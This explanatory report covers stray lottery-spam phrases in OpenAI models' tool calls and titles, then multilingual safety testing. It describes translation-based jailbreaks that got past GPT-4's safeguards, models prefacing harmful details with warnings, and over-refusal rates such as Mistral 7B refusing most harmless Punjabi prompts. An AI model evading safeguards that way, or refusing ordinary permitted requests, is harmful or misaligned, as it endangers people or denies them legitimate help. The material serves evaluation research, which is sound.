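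In this log, the message had already gone wrong at "+#+#+#+#+#+", before any Armenian or Chinese text. A commenter had suggested before the log appeared that unusual characters might be preventing the software from recognizing the tool call, and they may contribute to the problem.

The Japanese developer reported seeing Chinese only when the conversation was long, and said that Codex 5.2 had done the same task without producing any Chinese. Yet the model had only 37,759 tokens of input when it wrote the faulty reply, about 15 percent of the 258,400 it could hold. A long conversation may make the fault more likely, but the fault can occur well below the model's limit.

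### OpenAI's response and the conversation titles

OpenAI's support account asked in the Codex thread for examples and whether other models produced similar characters. A later post asked for the IDs of affected requests. The company publicly acknowledged the problem in late July, after reports about scheduled Codex tasks. Pinheiro gives the date as July 24. Huxiu's *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026) ("Why does ChatGPT keep stuffing pornography and gambling ads into its titles?"), an article by Peng Haixing of the Chinese technology site ifanr, gives July 25. Pinheiro writes from Brazil and Peng for a Chinese audience, so time zones may explain the difference. According to Peng, OpenAI said it knew of the problem and expected future model updates to solve it.

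By then, developers in China had been joking about the fault for months. In April, a user of the forum LINUX DO suspected that someone had hacked the reseller they used to access OpenAI's models, because lottery advertisements kept appearing. Others congratulated the user, because the advertisements proved that the reseller was supplying genuine OpenAI models.

In August, the phrases started to appear in ChatGPT's conversation titles, where people who had never used a tool call could see them. In one of Peng's examples, ChatGPT titled a conversation about Sisyphus 解释西西弗斯幸福 娱乐主管, "explain Sisyphus's happiness" followed by "entertainment manager", a job title from gambling advertisements. The title of a conversation about filling in one's education ended with the beginning of the Armenian word for "level".

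OpenAI has not described how it creates titles. A 2023 record of ChatGPT's network traffic showed that the web page requested the title separately from the answer. In 2026, titles often appeared before the answer did, and a bad title could appear above a clean answer. From this evidence, Peng concluded that a separate, smaller model probably writes the titles.

Another faulty title suggests that this model reasons before it answers. Peng had asked for a set of comics, and the title began with the Chinese for "create comics" and the Kannada word for "picture". It continued in English with what looks like the model's private reasoning, including a reminder that the title must be one to four words in Chinese. Another title ended in "#+#+#+#+", nearly the same string as in the Japanese log. Peng takes these cases as evidence that the model often fails to stop after finishing a title.

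Peng found that the phrases became less common in ChatGPT's conversation titles during September and had nearly disappeared from its answers and visible reasoning by October. Peng suggests that OpenAI may have started checking titles and regenerating bad ones, which would explain why a few still got through. Pinheiro, a physicist, saw one on October 16, when a phone notification about a conversation on creativity and scientific discovery, held entirely in Portuguese, contained 彩在线, which resembles the wording of online lottery sites. Users of OpenAI's forum were still discussing a gambling phrase in a title on November 27, four months after the company's statement, though the case may have been an old one.

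### Damage and frequency

The damage was mostly practical. Tool calls failed without running, advertisements ended up in code, an automatic grader broke down, and a developer paid for an endless loop. The fault affected users working in English, Japanese and Portuguese as well as Chinese. None of the reports describes a model giving harmful help that it would otherwise have refused, so they are evidence about reliability rather than refusals.

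No one outside OpenAI knows how often the fault occurs. People post about strange outputs but rarely about normal ones, so forum posts cannot show the failure rate. If a service handled 100 million tool calls a day and one in a million failed this way, there would be a hundred failures a day. That could produce many forum posts even though almost no user would ever see a failure. Peng's observation that the phrases became rarer is also not based on a count.

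The number of posts is a poor guide too. The developer with the endless loop posted the same output in two threads, which makes one incident look like two. Secondhand accounts can also differ from the original posts. Peng attributes the January report about Codex to GPT-5.3, but Ryan_Rosztoczy1 didn't name a model in the post. Outsiders can't rerun a failure on the same model, because they don't have its weights and OpenAI can update the version behind a name like "chat-latest".

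The contents of the posts are more informative, because unrelated companies received some of the same odd phrases.

| Phrase | Meaning | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 【อ่านข้อความเต็ม | An opening bracket and the Thai for "read the full text" | Telephone assistant, hypothesis tool, insurance system |
| สามสิบเอ็ด | Thai for "thirty-one" | Telephone assistant, hypothesis tool |
| 天天中彩票粤 | "Win the lottery every day" and a character for Guangdong province | Codex, hypothesis tool |
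| 彩神争霸 | The name of a lottery site | Hypothesis tool, insurance system |

The vocabulary has about 200,000 tokens, so this much overlap among a handful of reports would be very unlikely if the models were producing tokens at random. Something about the models must make these particular phrases more likely.

### Hackers, hidden advertising and broken text

The overlap is also evidence against a break-in, which many users suspected first. An attacker would have had to compromise several unrelated companies in the same way, or else OpenAI itself. The developer who asked *Is ChatGPT hacked?* had found no sign of tampering with the company's account. The system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) contained no Chinese text, and web search was off, so the model couldn't have just picked up the phrases from a web page. Spam in the training data would explain all this without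 an attacker, since spammers had already spread these phrases across the web to reach human readers.

These phrases contain no links, often combine several competing lottery sites, and break the product in which they appear, so they are unlikely to be advertisements that OpenAI was secretly testing. One forum user raised this possibility, and Peng also rejects it.

Another commenter blamed faulty text encoding in the insurance company's software. Encoding errors usually turn readable text into meaningless symbols. They don't produce correctly spelled advertisements in Chinese and Thai, and they couldn't explain why the same phrases appeared in ChatGPT's titles.

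### Trouble at the markers

Peng's idea that the model fails to stop fits the titles and the telephone assistant, where the stray text followed a complete title or a valid command. It fits Codex and the insurance system less well, because most of the phrases there appeared in the middle of a tool call. In all these cases, the model was at or near a point where the format requires a marker, and it wrote ordinary text instead.

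Two API settings may be connected with the fault. The developer with the endless loop had capped the number of tool calls at zero and switched off simultaneous calls. After removing both settings, the developer could no longer reproduce the fault, but wasn't sure whether this was a coincidence. The insurance company also had simultaneous calls switched off.

If such a setting makes OpenAI's software forbid the marker that a call needs, the model would have to write the next-best token, however poor. This would explain why the model otherwise continued the call almost correctly. A developer could test this by sending the same few thousand requests with and without each setting and counting the failures. The explanation wouldn't cover every case, because ChatGPT users don't control these settings. Also, a fault that appears once in thousands of requests can seem to vanish after any change.

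A missing marker explains where the stray text appears, but not why it so often advertises a lottery.

### Why lottery phrases?

According to Peng, the model treats the leftover tokens as meaningless because OpenAI removed the advertisements before pretraining, though the evidence for that removal is mixed. In Peng's account, when the model malfunctions and produces gibberish, it draws on a "junk room" of such tokens and usually outputs an advertisement, because advertisements are the most numerous.

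The numbers don't support this. Peng cites a finding that 98 percent of certain tokens come from advertisements, but it covers only the vocabulary's Chinese tokens with six or more characters. Miyashita flagged 9,819 tokens in gpt-oss as possibly under-trained. Even if these included all 773 polluted tokens that Zhang and colleagues counted, those would make up only 8 percent of the flagged tokens. The telephone assistant also produced its stray tokens with the randomness set to zero, a setting at which a model doesn't draw tokens at random.

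A better version of the idea relies on how a model scores a token, which is by w · h, where w is the token's unembedding and h is the model's summary of the text so far. An absent token's w ends up pointing roughly opposite to the usual h, so its score is normally low. But if something puts the model into a very unusual state, h may point the other way, and the score will rise.

Suppose h normally equals (3, 1), an ordinary token has the unembedding (1, 0.5), and an under-trained token has (−0.3, −0.1). Their scores are 3.5 and −1.0, so the ordinary token is much more likely. If h changes to (−3, 1), the ordinary token's score drops to −2.5 and the under-trained token's rises to 0.8. Without any randomness, the more likely token is now one that hardly ever appeared in the model's training data.

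The two unassigned code points from the telephone assistant support this explanation, because such characters almost never occur in real text. But a real vocabulary has many thousands of well-trained tokens whose unembeddings point in all directions, and some of them should score high even for an unusual h. Miyashita's measure of length was less than a tenth of the average for the gambling phrases in gpt-oss. Tokens with such short unembeddings always score close to zero, so they can have the highest score only if every ordinary token scores even lower. The models that wrote the advertisements may have quite different weights from gpt-oss.

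The other stray text is also hard to explain this way, because a model cannot learn the meaning of a token that never appears in its training data. Armenian and Telugu words for "commentary" appeared in place of that word, and a Kannada word for "picture" followed a Chinese word for comics, which shows that the model had learned what these tokens mean. "Entertainment manager" after a title about happiness could be a similar case, since the Chinese word for "entertainment" has some connection with happiness.

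One user in the Codex thread thought that OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on polluted data, which would mean the spam was in post-training. This would explain the link between the advertisements and tool calls. Spam pages contain no calls to a tool for updating insurance records, and models learn the format of such calls mainly in post-training. If even a few post-training examples had an advertisement in place of a marker, the model could have learned the combination directly. Developers often train on text written by earlier models, so a rare fault in one model could produce such examples and spread to the next.

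There is no direct evidence that OpenAI's post-training data contains lottery phrases next to tool calls. But other odd habits have appeared between one model and the next without a change of vocabulary. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and that references to such creatures increased even more with GPT-5.4. The most direct test would be to search the post-training data for the lottery phrases, which only OpenAI can do.

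### The same vocabulary without the fault

The developer of the telephone assistant never saw the fault with GPT-4.1, which has the same vocabulary as GPT-5.2. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, however, GPT-4.1 could repeat only about half of the polluted tokens. A model can therefore be bad at reading these tokens without tending to write them, and the tendency to write them must come partly from how OpenAI trained or runs the newer models. This evidence comes from one developer, who doesn't say how many calls GPT-4.1 handled. A single developer's clean result can mislead, since Codex 5.2 produced no advertisements on the Japanese task although GPT-5.2 produced them for other developers.

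It is unclear whether models from other companies have the fault. A commenter on the scheduled Codex tasks wrote that it also affects Google's Gemini and models from other vendors, while Peng claims that models with clean vocabularies have never had it. Neither gives an example or a test. The commenter may have meant stray foreign words in general, which a model can produce even if its vocabulary has no spam tokens.

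If a Gemini model wrote Chinese lottery advertisements after a failed tool call, that would be strong evidence that the fault doesn't depend on advertisements stored as single tokens, because Zhang and colleagues found none in the related Gemma vocabulary. Naver's HyperCLOVA X would allow the opposite test, because its vocabulary has dozens of Korean gambling and massage advertisements. If polluted tokens tend to appear whenever a model misses a marker, HyperCLOVA X's failed tool calls should sometimes contain these advertisements.

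## How safely models answer in different languages

Evidence about refusals comes mainly from studies since 2023 that gave models the same harmful requests in several languages and compared the answers, usually without examining the models' vocabularies. These studies often found that harmful answers were more common outside English. In Anthropic's models from early 2026, this gap had nearly closed for Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and three other widely spoken languages. Older open models had larger gaps in some languages. Few recent figures exist for languages with little text online.

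### Building a test

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a multilingual safety test run jointly by AI safety institutes and other official bodies from eight countries and the European Union. They took 699 prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its instructions, and 148 concerned private information. Violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property had 100 prompts each. Some prompts were harmless, to test whether the models could distinguish them from requests they should refuse or handle carefully.

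The institutes translated the prompts into nine languages, partly by machine, and native speakers checked the translations. Cantonese needed heavy editing because the translation software kept producing Mandarin and simplified characters. For some languages, only some of the prompts were ready in time for the test.

Another language model, called the judge, then labels the answers. In *Lost in Translation?* (2026), the judge decides separately whether the model refused and whether it produced something harmful, so each reply can get one of four combinations of labels. The refusal rate is the share of replies labeled as refusals. The harmful-answer rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share labeled as harmful.

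| Refused? | Harmful? | Typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | A plain refusal |
| No | Yes | Help with the harmful request |
| Yes | Yes | A refusal followed by harmful details |
| No | No | Safe advice, an answer to a different question, or gibberish |

The last row makes languages harder to compare because it groups sensible answers with broken ones. In the joint test, one prompt asked in Telugu whether a certain man in Yokohama was another person's biological parent. The reply switched between barely intelligible Telugu and English, and described the birthplace of an American actress. It revealed nothing about the man, but that doesn't show the model would protect anyone's privacy. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) warns that tests with free-form answers often don't distinguish unsafe behaviour from a basic failure to write the language.

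### What to do with garbled replies

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and the same 100 in a language it knows poorly.

| | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and other safe replies | 92 | 64 |
| Harmful answers | 7 | 6 |
| Garbled or irrelevant replies | 1 | 30 |
| Failure rate if garbled replies count as unsafe | 8% | 36% |
| Failure rate if they count as safe | 7% | 6% |
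| Failure rate if they are left out | 7.1% | 8.6% |

Depending on how garbled replies are counted, the model is more than four times as unsafe in the other language, slightly safer, or slightly less safe. The 6 percent figure measures how often a user could actually get harmful help from this model. If a later version wrote the language fluently, the 30 garbled replies could become refusals or harmful answers. The 8.6 percent figure is what the rate would be if they split in the same proportions as the other 70.

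The judge can also make mistakes. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which compares refusals in English and Somali, uses a judge with three labels instead of two and has a native speaker check a sample of its decisions. The paper reports both the raw agreement between the two and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of answers on which the judge and the human agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but in their usual proportions. If both label 90 percent of answers as refusals and 10 percent as compliance, they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. If they in fact agree on 90 percent, kappa is only 0.44. Raw agreement can therefore be high on a model that refuses nearly everything, even if the judge misses many of the harmful answers.

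Failure rates in two languages also can't be compared if one is based on five attempts per request and the other on one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) notes that trying several disguised versions of a request uncovers more failures than trying one, simply because the model has more chances to fail. If each attempt independently succeeds 10 percent of the time, at least one of five attempts will succeed 41 percent of the time.

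### The first studies

*SomaliBench Eval* traces this research to two papers from 2023. Yong and colleagues found that harmful requests translated into low-resource languages could get past GPT-4's safeguards, and Deng and colleagues found that harmful answers were more likely in these languages.

*All Languages Matter* (2023) compared four widely used models. ChatGPT was the safest, but it still did much worse in other languages than in English. In one example, it answered safely in English but not in Chinese. The hardest category was "commonsense safety", where the request isn't openly violent and the model needs everyday knowledge to see that someone could get hurt. A model that would refuse an openly violent request in some language can still answer one of these requests unsafely because it doesn't understand the situation well enough in that language.

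*The Language Barrier* (2024) added that models follow instructions less well in low-resource languages, so their replies are less relevant. The early studies therefore reported both effects from the numerical example, more harmful answers and more useless ones.

Most safety research was still about English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues surveyed the field in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) and called for researchers to document which languages they test and to measure safety across languages. Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues concluded in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety* (2025) that a large gap in ability and safety remained for many languages outside a small, globally dominant group.

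### The joint test by safety institutes

Vij and colleagues tested two open models, Mistral Large and the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, in English and nine other languages. They labelled the models "Model A" and "Model B" in the published results, without revealing which was which. Human annotators judged an answer acceptable if it was both safe and relevant. On average, 85.1 percent of Model A's answers and 73.7 percent of Model B's were acceptable.

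Both models generally did somewhat worse outside English, but their results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Mandarin and Japanese lagged behind English, as did Swahili, so the shortfall was not confined to languages with little training text.

Because an acceptable answer had to be relevant, these figures measure language skill as well as safety. Annotators found more invented or meaningless text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili than in the other languages. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for unusual cases during the exercise and recommend separate labels for gibberish, off-topic replies and mixed languages in future tests.

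Safety varied widely by type of request. The models did worst on jailbreaks in every language, particularly outside English. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. Requests to violate intellectual property were the least successful in most languages. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in some other languages, trailing the best of them by about 8 percentage points for Model A and 14 for Model B. A single figure for the gap between English and other languages averages over these differences.

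A single figure for a language can hide differences between models. In Swahili, the two models differed by as much as 31 points in some categories, about twice the largest overall gap between English and any other language. For a Swahili speaker, the choice of model can therefore matter more than using Swahili rather than English.

A common failure was a reply that began with a warning and then gave part of the harmful information. The institutes saw this in Mandarin, Cantonese, Malay, Telugu and Swahili, and in English answers about privacy. In one English case, the model warned that finding someone's home address from an internet address could be illegal, and then outlined how to do it.

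Most of the results come from a single run. The institutes repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese and considered the results consistent enough. They had only a few annotators for most languages. They also placed the instructions that a jailbreak is meant to override in the same message as the jailbreak, which made it harder for the models to identify which instructions had priority. The low scores for jailbreaks may partly reflect this setup.

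### Per-language results in 2026

Commercial developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures by language. Its testers give each model harmful requests in English and six other languages and report the share of replies that did not help with the harm. The table converts these figures into harmful-answer rates. The first four rows come from Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, and the last three come from its April card for Claude Mythos Preview, whose tests used an updated set of requests.

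| Model | Test | English | Chinese | Arabic | French | Hindi | Korean | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | February | 1.40% | 2.66% | 1.81% | 1.54% | 2.08% | 2.91% | 1.96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February | 1.00% | 1.61% | 1.21% | 1.00% | 1.61% | 1.64% | 1.05% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February | 0.52% | 0.34% | 0.18% | 0.18% | 0.17% | 0.36% | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 0.89% | 0.36% | 0.13% | 0.28% | 0.22% | 0.28% | 0.39% |
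| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 1.63% | 0.64% | 0.29% | 0.84% | 0.41% | 0.49% | 0.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April | 2.00% | 1.64% | 1.07% | 1.71% | 0.68% | 1.22% | 1.96% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | 2.36% | 2.47% | 2.10% | 2.22% | 1.94% | 1.99% | 2.03% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the familiar pattern of answering less safely outside English. It gave harmful answers almost twice as often in Chinese as in English, and slightly more than twice as often in Korean. The gap between Chinese and English was 1.26 percentage points, or about 13 extra harmful answers per 1,000 requests. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 instead did worst in English.

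In Mythos Preview, Chinese had the highest rate of the seven languages, but it was only 0.11 points above English, a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic doesn't give error margins for individual languages. The margin for all seven together is 0.12 points, and if each language had a seventh of the requests, its own margin would be about √7 times as large, or 0.32 points. By the same estimate, the gap in Sonnet 4.5 was too large to be chance.

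A model's rates on the two tests aren't comparable. Opus 4.6 appears in both, and its English rate nearly doubled between them. Anthropic had added requests about illegal drugs, which also account for most of the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. The test changed again before Claude Fable 5 was released in June. Anthropic's card for that model lists an overall harmful-answer rate of 4.14 percent for Mythos Preview, compared with 2.16 percent in April.

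The seven languages tested all have many speakers and a good deal of text online, so the results don't extend to languages like Somali or Telugu. Anthropic also describes the February test as nearly saturated, meaning that recent models score too close to perfect for it to distinguish them well. A harder version with disguised intentions exists only in English. The joint test found the largest language differences on jailbreaks, so a gap could remain on difficult requests even after it has closed on plain ones.

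The gap is harder to follow in later cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, combines the harmful-request results for all seven languages. The harmful-answer rate was 5.33 percent for the model alone and 0.47 percent on Anthropic's own website, where the model has standing instructions for handling sensitive topics. Anthropic attributes most of the increase over the previous model to requests about drugs and describes its grading as deliberately strict. The model often declined the explicit request and then added related practical details, much like the warnings in the joint test.

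An average across languages can hide poor safety in one of them. If a model gave harmful answers 2 percent of the time in six languages and 16 percent of the time in a seventh, the average would be only 4 percent.

Google publishes less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* card reports that the violation rate fell from the previous model by 5.45 percentage points on its multilingual safety test and by 1.35 points on its general text test. The card doesn't name the languages or give the rates themselves. A fall from 6 percent to about half a percent would be reported the same way as a fall from 40 percent to about 35, so the larger drop on the multilingual test might mean that other languages were catching up, but it isn't enough to show that they were.

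### Refusing harmless requests

A model can lower its rate of harmful answers by refusing more requests, including harmless ones. *How I Aligned Your Model* therefore pairs each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one and measures over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of request should have low rates of both harmful answers and over-refusal.

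*IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark for South Asian languages, found that the small open model Mistral 7B refused 61.6 percent of harmless prompts in Punjabi. The Qwen and Llama models refused around 22 to 33 percent of harmless prompts in most of the languages, while GPT-4o and Grok 3 refused the fewest. If Mistral 7B refused harmful Punjabi requests at a similar rate, it would appear somewhat safe on a test with only harmful requests, even though it was mainly unhelpful. Some refusals may also result from a model's poor grasp of the language rather than from caution.

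Over-refusal in Anthropic's models is much rarer but varies by language. In the February test, Opus 4.6 refused 0.37 percent of harmless requests in English, 0.56 percent in Chinese and 0.82 percent in Korean. The rates in Hindi (1.06 percent) and Arabic (1.09 percent) were about three times the English rate. The model also gave fewer harmful answers in Korean, Hindi and Arabic than in English. It was apparently a little more cautious overall in these three languages, so its lower harmful-answer rates there don't necessarily mean it judged requests better.

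By April this difference had also shrunk. Mythos Preview refused between 0.03 and 0.08 percent of harmless requests in every language, with English lowest and Chinese and Korean highest. It refused about one more request in every 2,000 in Chinese than in English.

The institutes found that French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi replies tended to avoid a direct "no", which would seem impolite. In Cantonese, the models sometimes advised the user against a plan or suggested legal alternatives without openly declining. A judge that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would undercount refusals in these languages.

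### Judges and filters outside English

Many services pair their main model with a guard model, which checks whether a request or an answer breaks a written policy. If the guard model misses more violations in Korean than in English, people writing in Korean are less protected, even when the main model behaves identically in both languages.

Direct evidence about current guard models is scarce. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* describes an open guard model built from gpt-oss. The model is intended to apply a policy to text, but OpenAI tested it in several languages as a chatbot. OpenAI acknowledges that this does not directly measure how well the model applies a policy to text in those languages.

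The joint test provides indirect evidence, because its judge had a similar task. Vij and colleagues compared the judge's labels with those of human annotators and found the following rates of disagreement:

| Language | Judge and humans disagreed |
|---|---|
| English, Cantonese, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 10.6% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
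| Japanese | 18.9% |

The judge's most common mistake was to accept an answer because it opened with a warning, even though the answer then became harmful. In one example, a user had a lock of hair from a named person at a known address and asked about using it for a DNA test. The model explained what such a test needs and recommended legal advice. The judge accepted this answer, but the human annotator did not, because it seemed to encourage the plan. A guard model that made the same mistake would let harmful text through.

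The disagreement isn't consistently higher in languages with less text available. Swahili has far less text online than Japanese, yet the judge agreed with the Swahili annotators much more often. Some of the disagreement could come from the annotators, who sometimes changed their minds when they saw an answer again. The Cantonese figure also understates the disagreement, because the Cantonese test had no jailbreaks, the category with the most disagreement in every other non-English language where the institutes tested it.

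For Mandarin, a disagreement on about one answer in ten is as large as many of the safety gaps between languages that such tests are meant to measure. A study that relies on the judge alone could miss a real gap between Mandarin and English, or find one that comes only from the judge.

### Scarce data as an explanation

Most researchers attribute the gap to a shortage of data, which can affect both pretraining and post-training. A model pretrained on little text in a language understands requests less well and writes worse answers. If post-training included few examples in that language, the model has to rely on what it learned about refusing in English. *All Languages Matter* found that safety training in English carries over only partly to other languages.

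*The Language Barrier* tried to separate the effects of pretraining and safety training by training a model on a well-known collection of safety examples translated into different languages. This reduced harmful answers and improved instruction following in high-resource languages, but made little or no difference in low-resource ones. The result suggests that safety examples help only when the model has seen enough pretraining text in a language to understand them, although poor translations could also have weakened the training.

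*MPO* (2025) looked for the shortage inside three small open models from Meta, Google and Alibaba by measuring the "reward gap", which is how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one to the same request. It used 100 pairs of answers, translated into the target languages by Google Translate. The reward gap was clearly smaller in lower-resource languages, and it correlated to some extent with the models' harmful-answer rates. The models may have learned a weaker preference for safe answers in those languages, but clumsy translation could also shrink the gap by making both answers equally unnatural.

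Chinese is not generally considered a low-resource language, and *MPO* treats it as a dominant language alongside English for Alibaba's Qwen. A shortage of pretraining text therefore can't easily explain why Mandarin lagged in the joint test, or why Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse in Chinese than in English. Too few Chinese examples in post-training could explain both. The gap closed within a few Claude versions, which fits this explanation, but Anthropic has not said what it changed. Some researchers also blame the way tokenizers split text in languages other than English, but these tests don't examine that.

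### Do translated tests measure the right thing?

Critics of these benchmarks object that translation may change the meaning of a request. A Telugu speaker would not normally write a prompt in Telugu about a person in Yokohama, and an English name in the middle of a sentence makes the prompt a mix of languages. A model may respond differently to such a prompt than to a natural request with the same aim.

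The law that applies to a prompt can change with the language. The Canadian annotators who checked the Cantonese answers found that one prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was no longer a request to break the law, because the poem's copyright in Canada expired in 2016. A model that helped with it would have wrongly failed the test.

Vij and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of the mismatches between English and other languages came from differences in what the models wrote rather than from annotators' personal judgement. This makes the annotation more credible, but it doesn't rule out bad translation as a cause, because a badly translated prompt would also change what a model writes.

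The models failed only in English about as often as only in Cantonese, so there was no gap between the two languages. However, the Cantonese test had just 148 prompts, all about privacy or intellectual property, and included none of the jailbreaks, on which the models did worst in other languages. Because the test material differed, comparing the Cantonese results with those for other languages could be misleading.

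To examine the translation problem, *How I Aligned Your Model* compares English requests with two versions in each other language, one translated and one adapted to the local culture. The two versions share a source request, template and judge, but the adapted one replaces a detail with a local equivalent and sometimes rewords the text around it. Any systematic difference between their results should therefore come from the local detail and its wording. The direction of the difference depended on the model, even within a single language. Translated tests can thus make one model look safer than it is with natural local requests and another look less safe, so no fixed correction would repair the published scores.

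## Whether tokenization explains the safety gap

Languages with little training data also tend to need more tokens for the same text, so it is easy to confuse the effects of scarce data with those of a poorly fitting vocabulary. There are four possible routes from a vocabulary to unsafe answers:

1. A harmful request contains a polluted token, which confuses the model and keeps it from refusing.
2. Spam takes up places in the vocabulary that ordinary words could have had, so the tokenizer cuts those words into more pieces.
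3. Heavy cutting, whatever its cause, weakens the model's grasp of a harmful request.
4. A developer filters the text in some language carelessly and also neglects safety training in it. Polluted tokens and weak safety then appear together, but neither causes the other.

Losing places to spam matters for safety only if heavy cutting itself does harm.

### Polluted tokens in the request

GPT-4o misreads many of the long Chinese tokens that Yang and colleagues tested, and the GlitchPatch experiments make it plausible that a badly learned token can interfere with a refusal. But this can explain the safety gap only if the requests in multilingual safety tests contain such tokens. Most of these requests are translated from English, and a translated question about tax fraud is unlikely to include a phrase from a lottery advertisement. A few polluted tokens, such as "watch online", could appear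 in requests about piracy. Running a public set of test requests through o200k_base would show how many polluted tokens they contain.

The safety gap also existed before the polluted vocabulary. In 2023, researchers got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests. At the time, GPT-4 used the cl100k_base tokenizer, in which Zhang and colleagues found no polluted Chinese tokens. Mandarin also lagged behind English in the safety institutes' joint test, even though one of the two models tested, Gemma 2, has no real Chinese spam in its vocabulary.

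### How many tokens a language needs

*Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026) summarizes two 2023 studies on unequal token counts across languages. Petrov and colleagues found that languages in non-Latin scripts can need 2 to 15 times as many tokens as English for the same content. Commercial services charge by the token, and Ahia and colleagues found that the price of processing the same content varied about tenfold between languages.

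Developers can reduce these differences by changing the vocabulary. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) gives the average number of tokens per word (fertility) before and after such a change. The developers measured it on 2,000 text samples in each language.

| Language | Tokens per word before | Tokens per word after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 2.05 | 1.66 | −19% |
| Bengali | 3.06 | 2.14 | −30% |
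| Tamil | 3.77 | 2.29 | −39% |
| Gujarati | 3.61 | 1.91 | −47% |
| Malayalam | 4.97 | 2.77 | −44% |
| Average of eight languages | 3.55 | 2.18 | −39% |

Comparing the two columns is safer than comparing the rows, because Tamil and Malayalam pack into one long word what Hindi spreads over several.

Languages with plenty of data can also have high token counts. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) compared current models, including GPT-5.4 with o200k_base, on Wikipedia articles in the European Union's 24 official languages. Anthropic's newer tokenizer, introduced with Claude Opus 4.7, produces about 30 percent more tokens than its predecessor for the same text. Claude's count averaged 50 percent above the median model's, ranging from 11 percent above in Bulgarian to 92 percent above in German, which has far more text online than Bulgarian.

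Some words are split into many tokens because of the rule that divides text before BPE starts. In the scripts used for Hindi and many other South and Southeast Asian languages, vowels are written as signs attached to consonants. If the rule accepts only letters and doesn't count these signs as letters, it splits words at the signs, and BPE cannot rejoin the pieces. According to *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters* (2026), developers easily mistake the result for a shortage of data and collect more text, which cannot help. The flaw doesn't affect Chinese characters or the Latin alphabet. The rule in o200k_base accepts vowel signs, which avoids the problem.

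### What 773 places are worth

If OpenAI had removed the spam before building o200k_base, BPE would have filled the 773 places with the next most frequent pairs. Under the simplified form of Zipf's law used earlier, a token ranked near 200,000 accounts for 1 in every 2.56 million tokens (12.8 × 200,000), so 773 of them account for about 0.03 percent. Each use of a new token replaces two tokens with one, so removing the spam would have saved about 3 tokens in every 10,000.

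A 20-word request in Malayalam takes about 99 tokens with the older vocabulary in the table and 55 with the newer one. Saving 3 tokens in 10,000 would reduce the 99 tokens by 0.03. Even if this estimate were ten times too low, the spam tokens would have almost no effect on how the tokenizer splits ordinary words.

The estimate assumes that BPE allocates vocabulary entries by overall frequency. A developer could noticeably reduce token counts in one small script by deliberately giving it all 773 entries that the spam occupies, but BPE would not have allocated them that way. Larger reductions take many more entries. The Indian-language model's developers also tried adding 64,000 entries, more than 80 times as many as the spam occupies. This lowered token counts further than the vocabulary they chose, but it required a second embedding table and gave worse results in one language.

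### Do more tokens make a model less safe?

If spam tokens barely change how many tokens other words need, the vocabulary space they take up can't explain the safety gap. Splitting words into many tokens could still matter for reasons unrelated to spam. *The Token Tax* (2025) tested ten models on five subjects and found that accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations, though the relationship was statistically significant in only 24. The study measured knowledge rather than safety. According to the paper, languages with little training text also tend to have high token counts, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

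*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* comes closer to measuring safety. It tested whether six open models favor replies that agree with a user's harmful or mistaken view. In one example, the user plans to evade taxes through an offshore company and asks the model to agree that smart people find ways around taxation. The study compared the probabilities each model gave to two prepared replies, one agreeing and one refusing or disagreeing, rather than having the models write answers. The table shows how often each model favored the agreeing reply. The last column covers Assamese, Burmese, Khmer, Lao and Odia, which are almost absent from the usual post-training data.

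| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages | Almost absent languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

In general-purpose models such as Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, agreement was more common in languages with more tokens per word. The study concludes that splitting words into many tokens causes the failure. As evidence, it cites Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M, which it says have vocabularies suited to Indian languages and which do about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But the study also says both models received special training for these languages. That training alone could explain the result. The study's analysis of token counts also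 doesn't control for the amount of training data.

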